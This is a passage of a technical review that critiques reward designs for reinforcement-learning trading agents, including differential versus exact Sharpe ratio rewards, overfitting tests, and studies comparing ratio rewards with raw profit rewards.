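| Agent or benchmark | Probability of overfitting | Return, May–June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ten divisions | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| PPO, five-fold | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| TD3, ten divisions | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| PPO, single validation period | 17.5% | −49.4% |
| SAC, ten divisions | 21.3% | −59.5% |
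| Equal amounts of all ten | | −47.8% |

Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns, but the table barely supports this. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than the PPO agent that failed the overfitting test, and two of the three agents that passed did worse than holding equal amounts of each asset. The test period was only 58 days, and an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated over that period has a standard error of about 2.5.

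Test data also influenced the results. The agents sold everything whenever a volatility index went above about 90, a level the researchers set from the index's average during the two crashes in the test period. The probabilities may also be too low, because the researchers averaged returns from overlapping validation sets before cutting the table of returns into blocks. If the program follows their description, returns from the same dates can enter both the selection set and the test set.

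A more basic reason why a low probability of overfitting did not prevent losses is that the test compares trials only with each other. If every agent loses money to trading costs, the one that trades least may rank first in every block, giving a probability of overfitting near zero.

Gençay's more recent experiments apply the luck threshold during the search. In 37 searches, the program could accept a strategy only if its ratio exceeded the threshold for the trials so far, and 36 of them ended without an accepted strategy. All 16 searches without this rule reported one. On later data, the confidence interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio contained zero, including the interval for the one strategy accepted under the rule, whose ratio was 0.58. These programs used a language model to search for strategies and did not train agents by reinforcement learning, but selection by luck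 works the same way in both.

### A filter for agents, with no effect on what they learn

Gençay shows how a search could lower its own threshold if a designer put the deflated ratio into the reward. A new trial with an average score raises $K(N)$ slightly but reduces the variance by more. Starting from 50 trials, another 50 with exactly the average score lower the threshold by 22%, so a search can help its best strategy pass by adding copies of an average one. Gençay proposes either a minimum for the variance or a threshold that can rise but never fall. The second removes the direct benefit of adding copies, but the search still has some incentive to avoid bold experiments that might raise the threshold permanently.

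Even when the designer counts every trial accurately, using the same threshold for all candidates does not change which one ranks first. The threshold only determines whether the designer should trust the top candidate's result. An agent trained on a 20-day ratio still learns from the same noisy rewards, and its training is also a search that the count of trials leaves out, since each parameter update produces a slightly different policy. The designer has to fix these problems in the reward and the simulator, with longer windows or step-by-step rewards and with episodes that the agent cannot end early.

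The tests also miss ratios that are high for bad reasons other than luck. The trader described earlier, which held 1% of its normal position while the program counted interest as profit, had a yearly ratio of about 32. Among 100 ordinary agents, it would easily pass the deflated test and rank first in almost every block.

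## Optimising the exact Sharpe ratio instead of the differential one

The differential Sharpe ratio can penalise large gains, favour bigger bets after losses, and reward an agent for going flat. These faults might come partly from the Sharpe ratio itself and partly from the approximation, which replaces the change in the ratio with its rate of change at $\eta = 0$. Three recent works remove the approximation, so any faults that remain must have another cause.

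### How the differential rewards add up

If $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_T$ are the running ratios over an episode, then

$$S_T - S_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(S_t - S_{t-1}) \approx \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t.$$

Each ratio between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum).

Suppose the daily trader of the earlier examples, with a running ratio of 0.05, earns +1%, −2% and +3% on successive days. At $\eta = 0.01$ the differential rewards are 0.95, −2.16 and 2.77, which predict a total rise in the ratio of 0.0157, while the actual rise is 0.0151. At $\eta = 0.08$ the predicted rise is 0.116 and the actual rise is 0.098, so the error grows from 4% to 18%. Small errors can also accumulate. If daily returns have a skewness of −1, then even at $\eta = 0.01$ the predicted total drifts below the true one by about 0.05 every 1,000 days, which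 is as much as this trader's running ratio.

Even if the differential Sharpe rewards added up without error, their sum would only measure the change in a running Sharpe ratio, which gives older returns less weight. At $\eta = 0.01$, a return 250 days before the end of the episode has 8% of the weight of the last one. An agent that counts all its rewards equally is therefore trained mainly to do well in the final year, however long the episode is.

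Discounting changes the goal again, because the intermediate ratios no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(S_t - S_{t-1}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}S_t + \gamma^{T-1}S_T - S_0.$$

The agent now maximises a weighted average of the ratios at each step. With a discount rate of 0.9, about 65% of the weight falls on the next ten steps, and the ratio at the end of a year gets almost none.

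The agent also needs to observe its own past returns, because the best position under the differential reward depends on their running average. If it observes only prices and its position, it can at best learn a compromise between the best position after good returns and the best position after bad ones.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-step example in which an agent does worse if it doesn't know its earlier reward. The agent's score is the smaller of two rewards. The first is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. The gamble is better after a +1, with an average score of 0.7 against 0, but the certain 0 is better after a −1, with a score of −1 against an average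 of −1.1. An agent that knows its first reward can therefore average −0.15. Without that knowledge, the best it can do is always gamble, which averages −0.2. An older algorithm that ignored the first reward settled on the certain 0 and averaged −0.5.

### Rewarding the change in the exact ratio

Nägele and colleagues add a few running statistics to the agent's observations and reward it after every step with the exact change in its score. For the Sharpe ratio, the statistics are the mean return, the mean squared return and the number of returns so far. The first two are $A$ and $B$ with an adaptation rate of $1/n$ for the $n$th return, so every return in the episode ends up with the same weight.

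Take the first three months of the opening example, with returns of +4, −2 and +3%:

| Return | Mean | Mean square | Standard deviation | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | 4.00 | 16.00 | 0 | set to 0 | 0 |
| −2% | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| +3% | 1.67 | 9.67 | 2.62 | 0.635 | 0.302 |

The rewards add up to 0.635, the exact ratio of the three months. The earlier figure of 0.52 used the sample standard deviation. After a single return the standard deviation is zero, so the program needs a convention for the first ratio, such as setting it to zero.

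Nägele and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the expected sum of these rewards equals the expected final ratio, so a designer can use an ordinary learning algorithm unchanged. The method also extends to other scores. For a Sortino ratio with a fixed target, the agent would need the average squared shortfall instead of the mean square. For a Calmar ratio, it would need the account's peak and the other facts that drawdown rewards depend on.

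The equality holds only without discounting. If the same three returns arrive in the order +4, +3, −2%, the first two are so similar that the ratio jumps to 7, then falls to 0.635. The rewards are 0, 7 and −6.365, which still sum to 0.635. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the discounted sum is 1.14 for this order and 0.54 for the original, even though the final ratio is the same. Early rewards can also be erratic, as they are here. Later rewards become very small because each new return has little weight in the ratio (only 0.001 for the thousandth), whereas the differential reward stays on roughly the same scale throughout.

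### A test on eleven stock-market sectors

Nägele and colleagues compared the two rewards in a trading environment designed by Sood and colleagues. Each day the agent divides its money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, after observing their past returns and several measures of volatility. The data run from 2006 to 2021. For each reward, the researchers used PPO to train five agents with different random seeds on five years of prices, checked them periodically on the following year, and tested the best one on the year after that. They did this for ten periods, each starting a year after the previous one, and repeated the whole experiment with five sets of five seeds.

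| Average Sharpe ratio | Differential reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Evaluation year | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test year | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the five sets of seeds. The exact reward gave a clearly higher ratio on the training years, but the difference was not significant on the evaluation and test years. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and expect the exact reward to do consistently better once designers can train on realistic simulated markets. That may be right, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

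A ratio above 10, which is believable only as a yearly figure, means that the agents had largely memorised the training prices. The differential reward also works worst in this range. A yearly ratio of 10.5 is about 0.66 per day, so the reward falls as a day's return rises beyond about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The approximation exaggerates this fall, which may explain part of the gap in training. At the agents' test ratio of 0.5, the approximation is very accurate on ordinary days.

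The comparison has other limits. The exact method changes the agent's observations as well as its reward, so either change could have caused the training gap. The researchers kept the algorithm settings that Sood and colleagues had tuned for the differential reward, which may have disadvantaged the exact one. Judging by the spread between sets of seeds, the difference in test ratios has a standard error of about 0.12, so a true advantage of 0.2 for either reward could have gone undetected.

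### Predicting the statistics of future returns

In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the plain return as the reward but change how the algorithm combines future rewards. A standard algorithm learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards for each situation. Theirs learns to predict the number of returns still to come, their mean and their variance, then computes the Sharpe ratio from these predictions.

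This works because a program can build up the mean and the variance one return at a time, starting from the end. If the later returns have number $n$, mean $m$ and variance $v$, putting a return $r$ in front of them gives

$$n' = n+1, \qquad m' = \frac{nm+r}{n+1}, \qquad v' = \frac{n}{n+1}\,v + \frac{n\,(r-m)^2}{(n+1)^2}.$$

For the returns +4%, −2% and +3%, the program starts with the last one, which has a mean of 3 and a variance of 0. Adding −2 in front gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 6.25. Adding +4 in front of that gives a mean of 1.67 and a variance of 6.89, so the ratio is again 0.635.

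The agent no longer has to observe its past record, but in each situation it is judged only on the returns still to come. Maximising the ratio of those returns can lower the ratio of the whole episode. Suppose an agent has just earned 3% and can continue with returns of either 1.0% and 1.1% or 2% and 4%. Taken alone, the first pair has a ratio of 21 and the second a ratio of 3. Together with the 3% already earned, the first pair gives 1.8 and the second 3.7. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every situation. No such policy exists in this example, because the second pair is best when judged from the start of the episode and the first pair is best when judged a step later. Their equation for optimal policies therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best ratio for the episode.

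Tang and colleagues note that with PPO, whose policy chooses actions partly at random, their algorithm in effect combines the expected rewards of the steps instead of taking the expected value of the combined result. This can greatly distort a Sharpe ratio. For example, a bet that earns +5% or −3% with equal probability has a true ratio of 0.25 per step, but its expected return is 1% at every step, with no variation, so a ratio computed from expected returns is infinite. Training on a fixed price history limits this error because the only randomness comes from the agent's own choices, but in a simulator with random prices the algorithm could ignore much of the risk.

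They tested the method in the same sector environment, with five seeds and the same ten periods:

| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test years |
|---|---|
| Differential reward | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| Change in the exact ratio | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

Tang and colleagues describe this as superior performance, but the spread across seeds is about as large as the differences between methods. With five seeds, the new method's lead over either of the others is about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Each agent trained for 7.5 million steps on five years of prices, so it saw each trading day roughly 6,000 times, which again made memorisation likely. The discount rate was 0.9. If the agents rewarded with changes in the exact ratio also used this rate, they were trained to achieve a good ratio over something closer to the next two weeks than the whole episode,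 and the comparison understates what that method can do.

### Finding the best possible ratio

Ma and colleagues approach the problem theoretically, defining the Sharpe ratio on the rewards of single steps in an environment that runs forever. The ratio is $(m-m_0)/\sqrt{v}$, where $m$ is the long-run average reward, $m_0$ is the highest average available without risk, and $v$ is the long-run average of the squared deviations from $m$. They also treat a discounted version, which gives earlier steps more weight in both averages. In both versions, $v$ measures how much rewards vary from step to step, which can differ greatly from the uncertainty of the total. For example, a trader who alternates between +3% and −1% has a nearly certain total but a ratio of only 0.5 per step.

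Standard algorithms can't maximise a fraction directly, so Ma and colleagues use a method that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967. After subtracting $m_0$ from the rewards, they square the ratio, which is safe as long as the best ratio is larger in size than any negative one. The program guesses a value $k$ for the squared ratio, finds the policy with the highest $m^2 - kv$, and uses that policy's squared ratio as the next guess. With three policies to choose from, the calculation might go like this:

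| k | Bold: mean 3, variance 36 | Middle: mean 2, variance 4 | Cautious: mean 1, variance 0.64 | Next k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **9** | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | **3** | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1 | −27 | 0 | **0.36** | 1.56 |
| 1.56 | −47 | −2.25 | **0** | stop |

If any policy has a squared ratio above $k$, its score is positive. The highest-scoring policy must then have a positive score too, so its squared ratio is also above $k$. The guess $k$ therefore rises in every round until no policy has a squared ratio above it.

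Each round still contains a variance, which depends on the policy's own average and so isn't a sum of separate rewards. Ma and colleagues replace that average with a fixed number $y$, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with the reward

$$g_t = r_t^2 - (1+k)(r_t - y)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the original reward. If the solution has an average of $m'$, they show that it is at least as good as every policy whose average is no further from $y$ than $m'$ is. The program tries new values of $y$ until these intervals cover the full range of possible averages.

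Ma and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches the best possible ratio in a finite number of rounds, whereas earlier methods guaranteed only a policy that small changes could not improve. In random problems with 100 states and 100 actions, a faster version solved about 3,100 ordinary problems on average. That is practical for a computer, but the procedure requires every transition probability, which no trader knows. The tests used small artificial problems and no market data. Ma and colleagues present the work as a foundation for future learning algorithms.

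### What remains when the approximation is gone

One of those artificial problems shows that an algorithm guaranteed to find the highest Sharpe ratio can reject a better policy because of the ratio itself. The problem has three states with three possible actions in each. The policy with the highest Sharpe ratio, 9.9, earns 5, 5 and 4 in the three states and averages 4.67. Another policy earns 9, 5 and 4, averages 6.17, and spends slightly less time in the state that pays 4. Anyone who prefers higher rewards would choose the second policy, but its Sharpe ratio is only 2.8 because the rewards of 9 increase the variance.

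Tang and colleagues saw similar behaviour outside finance. They trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, using an objective that subtracted the variance of its rewards from their sum, and the craft stayed in the air until the episode ended. They suggest that the agent avoided trying to land because a success brings a large positive reward and a crash brings a large negative one.

The exact ratio also keeps the incentive to gamble after losses, but it limits the expected gain, which the differential reward does not. Suppose an agent has averaged −0.1% over 100 days with a standard deviation of 1%, giving a ratio of −0.10, and has one day left. If it holds cash, it finishes at −0.0995. If it bets 10% of the account on a fair coin toss, its expected final ratio is −0.071. The agent can use the running statistics that the exact method requires to determine precisely when the gamble is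 worthwhile. Holding cash after losses also still improves the ratio. With more time left, 100 days in cash would raise it from −0.10 to about −0.07, the same improvement as the coin toss.

Recursive aggregation removes this dependence on past results because it scores only future returns, but it doesn't optimise the ratio of the whole episode. For a trader with a realistic daily ratio and a small $\eta$, the approximation is a minor problem compared with a discount rate that is too low or an agent that can't observe its own record. A designer can fix both of those problems and keep the differential reward.

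## Ratio rewards compared with raw profit

In the three most detailed comparisons, agents trained on profit usually did at least as well as agents trained on a ratio, even on the Sharpe ratio, where an agent trained on that ratio should do better. Each comparison has flaws that make its result less certain. To compare the rewards properly, a researcher has to train both kinds of agent on the same prices, with the same algorithm and trading costs, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Few have done so.

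### Trading the euro against the dollar

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, Bertašius (2025) trained agents on the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, changing only the reward. The data were 15-minute prices from January 2022 to May 2025, with the first 70% used for training and the rest, about a year, for evaluation. Every agent used a deep Q-network and could be long, short or out of the market. It observed recent returns, a few trend indicators, its position and its share of cash. Bertašius trained each version with five random seeds for 50 episodes.

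Three of the rewards measured profit: the change in account value in money, the return and the log return. Three others adjusted for risk over the last 100 steps, or about one day: a Sharpe ratio, a Sortino ratio, and the average return minus a penalty for the worst losses. Bertašius then picked one reward from each group, the change in account value and the Sortino ratio, to compare in detail.

The profit agents gained 9.3% on average, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.14, while the Sortino agents gained 2.2%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.30. The Sortino agents also made more trades (273 against 186) and won a smaller share of them (38% against 66%). Their largest drawdown was about 10.0% of the starting account, compared with 7.6% for the profit agents. This contradicts Bertašius's own conclusion that risk-adjusted rewards lowered drawdowns.

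Dividing each gain by its Sharpe ratio gives a rough yearly volatility of 8% for the profit agents and 7% for the Sortino agents. The Sortino reward therefore did little to reduce risk, and the Sortino agents had a lower Sharpe ratio mainly because they earned less.

The thesis reports the agents' average reward, 0.178 per step, but not their Sortino ratios over the whole year. A trader with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.30 would normally have a Sortino ratio of about 0.003 per step over the whole year. If the reward was a plain Sortino ratio over 100 steps, the agents scored more than 50 times higher on these short windows than over the whole year. They may have learned to raise the windowed score without trading better. However, Bertašius gives the formula for the Sharpe reward but not for the Sortino reward, so the gap may have another cause.

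The standard deviation of the Sharpe ratio across seeds was 0.17 for the profit agents and 0.04 for the Sortino agents. A gap of 0.84 is far too large to be due to random variation between seeds. But all the agents traded in the same year, and an annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two rewards led to different policies, but weak evidence that the profit policy would win again in another year.

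The results are also not out of sample, because Bertašius saved each agent after every episode, tested all the saved versions on the evaluation data and kept the best one. This selection inflates the results for both rewards, and more so for the reward whose results vary more between episodes.

It is also unclear whether the agents paid trading costs. Bertašius describes a simulator that charges a commission and the spread between buying and selling prices, but later writes that the study excludes transaction costs. If the agents did pay, those costs could explain part of the gap in profit. At 0.02% per completed trade, the Sortino agents' 87 extra trades would have cost 1.7% of the account, about a quarter of the gap.

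### Thirty traders for each reward

In 2019, Steinmeister compared three rewards for trading the S&P 500: the return, the differential Sharpe ratio and the differential downside deviation ratio. The traders used the recurrent algorithm of Moody's group, with a single tanh unit and 86 inputs drawn from past returns and interest rates. Each month they chose a position between fully short and fully long, and they paid 0.5% of the amount traded. Steinmeister trained 30 traders for each reward on 240 months of data, tuned the settings on the next 200 months and tested the traders on the last 330, and they kept learning throughout.

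The traders trained on returns did best on average in the test, traded less often and had smaller drawdowns. They were also the most consistent, and all 30 had converged on much the same policy in the validation period. The traders trained on the differential Sharpe ratio had also converged on a common policy, but Steinmeister calls it "far more noisy and indecisive".

The downside traders split into two groups, one very profitable and one poor. Their final account values in the validation and test periods had a correlation of 0.92, so an investor could have picked good traders in advance. However, both periods contain the same kind of market, which makes the correlation less impressive. In a rising market, a trader that is usually long will tend to do well in both.

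A mistake in the reward may have caused the split. For gains, Steinmeister's formula divides by the cube of the downside deviation:

$$\frac{R-\tfrac12 A}{d^3} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{R-\tfrac12 A}{d}.$$

With a downside deviation of 3% a month (0.03), the printed version multiplies the reward for every gain by about 1,100 and leaves the penalty for losses unchanged. If the program contains the same error, the traders learned almost entirely from their profitable months. Gains in a rising market would teach a mostly long trader to go longer, gains in a falling market would teach a mostly short trader to go shorter, and losses would hardly correct either. This would produce two groups with opposite habits, and Steinmeister did find that some downside traders held far more short positions than the others.

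The training settings also differed between the three rewards. The differential Sharpe traders made 100 passes through the training data and the others made 500. The adaptation rate was 0.08 for the differential Sharpe reward but 0.001 for the downside reward, giving the latter a memory of 1,000 months, longer than the whole dataset. Steinmeister chose the low rate because the downside deviation can shrink towards zero after a run of good months. He also varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the policy's weights small, between rewards. Tuning each reward separately is reasonable, but it means the study compares three complete designs rather than the rewards alone.

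Training time mattered. When Steinmeister retrained the traders on the training and validation data together, the return traders improved the most, the differential Sharpe traders hardly changed and the downside traders became less profitable. Another 500 passes then made the downside traders much more profitable.

Steinmeister also contradicts himself about the differential Sharpe traders. In the main results, they significantly beat the market in the validation period, but in a later chapter on the same period, they trail the market and perform about as well as Treasury bills. He presents most results as charts, so it is hard to tell which account is right. He also points out that the 30 traders are not independent tests, since they all learned from the same history.

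### The same three rewards on 200 stocks

Liu and Yang tested the log return and the same two differential ratios as rewards for an agent trading the stocks of the 200 largest American companies. Each month the agent chose how much of each stock to buy or short. Its long positions added up to 100% of the account, and its short positions to another 100%. A separate neural network condensed the stocks' returns and 94 characteristics of each company into a few factors, which the agent observed. They retrained the agent every year on the previous ten years of data and tested it on the following year, from 2000 to 2020.

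They tested each reward with PPO and with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a single portfolio for each situation. For each combination, they trained five networks from different seeds and averaged the networks' portfolios. Averaging probably made the results more stable, but it leaves no measure of how much the seeds differed. They don't mention trading costs.

The table compares these results with those of the other two studies. Where there are two figures, the first is for the ratio reward and the second for the profit reward. For the 200 stocks, Liu and Yang report the Sterling ratio (the average return divided by the largest drawdown, so higher is better).

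| Market and ratio reward | Return | Sharpe ratio | Drawdown | Trading | Better on its own target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro–dollar, windowed Sortino | 2.2% / 9.3% | 0.30 / 1.14 | 10.0% / 7.6% | 273 / 186 trades | Not reported |
| S&P 500, differential Sharpe | Lower on average | Charts only | Deeper | More often | Unclear |
| S&P 500, differential downside | Lower on average | Charts only | Deeper | More often | Unclear |
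| 200 stocks, differential Sharpe, PPO | 6.3% / 24.6% | 0.41 / 0.94 | Sterling 0.02 / 0.07 | Not reported | No |
| 200 stocks, differential Sharpe, DDPG | −0.9% / 6.3% | 0.03 / 0.42 | Sterling 0.00 / 0.02 | Not reported | No |
| 200 stocks, differential downside, PPO | 22.6% / 24.6% | 0.85 / 0.94 | Sterling 0.05 / 0.07 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 200 stocks, differential downside, DDPG | 8.2% / 6.3% | 0.62 / 0.42 | Sterling 0.04 / 0.02 | Not reported | Not reported |

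With PPO, the log return produced the best agent on every measure Liu and Yang used. They write that this was always the case, but with DDPG the downside reward had the highest return, Sharpe ratio and Sterling ratio. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice between these two rewards. Switching from DDPG to PPO raised the log-return agent's Sharpe ratio by 0.52, while switching from the log return to the downside reward changed it by 0.09 with PPO and 0.20 with DDPG.

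Agents trained on the differential Sharpe reward had the lowest Sharpe ratios with both algorithms. This is the clearest result, but it is still uncertain. If the ratios are annualized, each has a standard error of about 0.22 over 21 years. If the agents' returns are also uncorrelated, the gap of 0.53 between the log return and the differential Sharpe reward with PPO is about 1.7 standard errors, and the gap between 0.94 and 0.85 is too small to distinguish from chance.

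The returns in the table cannot be compared across markets. Liu and Yang define their returns as the compound return over the test. If that means the whole 21 years, a return of 24.6% is about 1% a year, and modest trading costs could have turned it into a loss.

No row in the table shows a ratio reward improving the measure it was designed to improve. For the Sortino and downside rewards, this is partly because neither Bertašius nor Liu and Yang report their agents' Sortino ratios. In Saffell's earlier experiment on artificial prices, each group of traders did better on the ratio used as its reward, but the experiment compared only two ratios and included no traders rewarded for profit.

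### Less detailed reports

Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) reached a different conclusion. They trained agents on data from the FTSE, the British stock index, changing only the reward, then tested them on several other stock indices. They report that profit rewards led to aggressive trading and more variable results, while risk-aware rewards led to more stable policies and better control of drawdowns. The findings have so far appeared only in a conference abstract without figures, so it isn't clear how large the effect was or how much profit the risk-aware agents gave up.

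Testing on other indices is a strength of this design, because an agent that has only memorised its training prices gains nothing from them in another country's market. However, stock indices often rise and fall together, so tests on several indices over the same months provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests.

Pippas and colleagues cite a further exception, in which Lucarelli and colleagues found that Sharpe rewards outperformed profit rewards for agents based on deep Q-networks. Bertašius found the reverse with the same kind of algorithm. Lucarelli and colleagues used a hybrid reward that sorted Sharpe ratios into ranges, some of which raised the reward while others lowered it. This limits the effect of extreme ratios, which a plain windowed ratio passes on to the agent in full. Both results may therefore be right, although the markets and many other details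 also differed.

Nawathe, Panguluri and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, planned to try both the change in portfolio value and the differential Sharpe ratio as rewards for agents trading S&P 100 stocks. The agents also learned from news headlines and company filings, and did best with the combined data and a profit reward. This agrees with the three detailed comparisons, but the researchers were looking for a good combination of data, network and reward rather than trying to measure the effect of the reward alone.

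### Successful ratio agents without a profit agent beside them

Several studies that could be cited in favour of ratio rewards never compare them with a profit reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026, first presented at a workshop in 2023), Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues trained PPO agents with the differential Sharpe ratio as the reward, in the 11-sector environment described earlier. They compared the agents with mean-variance optimisation, a standard method that estimates the assets' average returns and how those returns move together, then calculates the portfolio with the highest estimated Sharpe ratio.

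Over ten test years, from 2012 to 2021, the agents earned an average of 12.1% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.17. Mean-variance optimisation earned 6.5% with a ratio of 0.68. The worst drawdown was 33% for both. Trades had no transaction costs, which probably didn't favour the agents, because they changed their portfolios less than mean-variance optimisation did.

However, the mean-variance method was a weak baseline. It estimated average returns from only the previous 60 days, while the agents had learned from five years of prices. For a sector with 20% annual volatility, a 60-day estimate has a standard error of about 41 percentage points a year, so the method was reacting mostly to noise. The comparison includes neither a profit-trained agent nor a portfolio that held all 11 sectors, so the result could be due to the reward, the algorithm, the longer history or the weak baseline.

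Sood and colleagues write that the differential Sharpe ratio gives more consistent returns than maximising profit, but they cite papers from 2001 and 2006 for this and don't test it themselves. Later work also raises doubts about the figure of 1.17. In the same environment and with the same reward, Nägele and colleagues measured an average test ratio of 0.53, and Tang and colleagues measured 0.29. The range from 0.29 to 1.17 for a single reward is wider than any gap between two rewards in the table above.

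Abbade and Costa's market simulator could also mislead a reader, because it contains three trading environments, each with a different reward. The main one uses the reward described earlier, the differential Sharpe ratio with a drawdown penalty. In the second, the agent can also borrow and sell short, and its reward is profit plus a Sharpe ratio over recent returns. In the third, the agent chooses portfolio weights, and its reward is the log return.

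The best agent gained 34% in the first environment and 32% in the third, while all the agents in the second did worse than an equally weighted index fund. These figures are weak evidence about the rewards because the environments differ in what the agent can do, and Abbade and Costa tuned the algorithms' settings in the first and third environments but not in the second.

They did vary the algorithm and the trading costs. One cost model charged a flat 0.1%, and the other charged more for orders that were large compared with the stock's trading volume. In the first environment, switching from the flat charge to the more realistic one cut the gain of the best PPO agent from 34% to 25%. For TD3, the same switch raised the gain from 24% to 30%.

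The effect on an untuned TD3 agent was even larger. With flat costs, the agent replaced 19% of its portfolio every day and spent about $200,000 a day on trading. With the realistic costs, it replaced 1% and spent about $8,000. If costs alone can change an agent's behaviour this much, a comparison of rewards under one cost model may not hold under another. Abbade and Costa's results also come from one test year, so even the differences between algorithms could be partly luck.

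Kashif and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diversified Portfolio Management Across Global Equity Markets*, compare five versions of an agent trained with SAC. The versions differ in both the reward and the structure of the policy, which chooses the portfolio weights either all at once or in stages. The effect of the reward can therefore be isolated only by comparing versions that are otherwise identical.

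Théate and Ernst (2020), in *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading*, aim to maximise the Sharpe ratio of a stock-trading agent, but choosing the ratio as the goal doesn't determine which reward best achieves it. They also warn that researchers in this field tend to publish good results, devise their own tests, and define trading costs differently or leave them out. These habits make it hard to combine results from different studies.

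### How much a perfect ratio reward could gain

The studies measured the results of different rewards but not the causes of those results. Profit rewards may succeed because the best policy for profit is often nearly the best for the Sharpe ratio too. The two policies are nearly identical for a trader that is always fully long or fully short, such as the 1998 index trader. Bertašius's agents could also leave the market, so a Sharpe reward could affect their behavior a little more.

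Suppose a daily trader can either take a fixed-size position or stay in cash, and trading is free. Its signal predicts a return of 0.06 standard deviations on half of all days and 0.01 on the other half. A profit reward favours trading every day, since every trade has a positive expected return. Trading every day gives an average return of 0.035 standard deviations a day and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.56.

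A Sharpe reward favours trading only on the better days. The average return falls to 0.03, but the standard deviation falls by 29%, so the yearly ratio rises to 0.67. Even a flawless ratio reward would therefore add only about 0.12. The two traders hold the same position half the time, which makes a difference between them easier to detect than one between unrelated traders, but it would still take about 170 years of returns to reach two standard errors, far longer than any normal test. A small disadvantage in learning could easily outweigh an advantage of this size.

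The goals of maximizing profit and maximizing a ratio would differ more if the agents could choose the overall size of their bets, which affects profit but not the ratio. Bertašius capped positions at the size of the account, and Liu and Yang fixed the total of the long and short positions. These limits prevent an agent trained on profit from simply taking more risk. But Liu and Yang's agents could still choose between a few large positions and many small ones, so their two goals differed more than those of a trader in one asset.

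### Noisier feedback

Steinmeister suggests that inaccurate risk estimates in the ratio rewards gave the traders confusing feedback, and that a more complicated goal may need more data. His adaptation rate of 0.08 supports the first explanation, because it gives the running Sharpe ratio a typical error of about 0.20, almost as large as the monthly ratio of a good strategy. If the running averages were accurate, the differential Sharpe ratio would be hardly noisier than profit for a trader with a low Sharpe ratio.

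Windowed ratios are noisier for a different reason. With Bertašius's window of 100 steps, only about 1% of the variation in the reward comes from the latest return, and the rest comes from the 99 before it. Each return affects 100 rewards, so an agent that values future rewards can still learn its effect. At his discount rate of 0.99, the discounted rewards reflect 63% of that effect, mixed with noise from earlier returns. For a trader with a ratio near zero, learning the effect of one decision would take about 1.8 times as many steps as with a profit reward.

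That handicap is probably too small to explain a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1.14 to 0.30. If noise were the main cause, the Sortino agents should have varied more from seed to seed than the profit agents, but they varied much less. The Sortino agents from all five seeds seem to have learned a similar, worse policy. Because they trained on the same prices, they may have shared some of the noise, but their similarity fits better with a reward that consistently favoured the wrong trades.

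In a related explanation, Liu and Yang argue that a neural network learns best when its inputs are directly linked to the reward. The factors their agent observed are a kind of return. In their charts, the log-return agent learns fastest, while the other two slow down sooner and fluctuate more. But a direct link between inputs and reward would help both algorithms, so it doesn't explain why the downside reward did better with DDPG.

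An agent can learn differently from two rewards even when they have the same best policy. In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, for example, the reward is the account's log return minus the market's. Subtracting the market's return does not change the best policy, but it gives the steady reward to an agent that holds the market instead of one that holds cash.

### Memorised prices and rising markets

Memorisation, rather than noise, might explain why the differential Sharpe reward did so much worse than the downside reward in Liu and Yang's test, even though the two are similar for traders with realistic ratios. Liu and Yang's agents trained on only 120 months of returns for 200 stocks, and a neural network can fit so few months very closely. In Nägele and colleagues' experiment, agents reached yearly Sharpe ratios above 10 on their training prices.

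At a yearly Sharpe ratio of 10, or 2.9 a month, a higher return lowers the differential Sharpe reward once the month's return is more than about 0.35 standard deviations above the average. If returns are normally distributed, that happens in more than a third of all months. An agent that had memorised its training data would lose reward in many of its best months, while larger gains would still raise the downside reward and the log return. Liu and Yang don't report the ratios their agents reached in training, so this remains a guess.

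A rising market can also favour a profit reward. If a trader can't forecast the market, staying long is usually the best policy for both profit and the Sharpe ratio, and an agent that learns this quickly and then stops trading will do well. An agent that keeps switching positions pays trading costs each time. Suppose an index has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.40 and a volatility of 15%, and each month a trader is randomly long with probability 80% or short with probability 20%. The trader's Sharpe ratio before costs is about 0.24. With Steinmeister's trading cost of 0.5%, switching positions costs about 3.8% of the account each year, which reduces the ratio to roughly zero.

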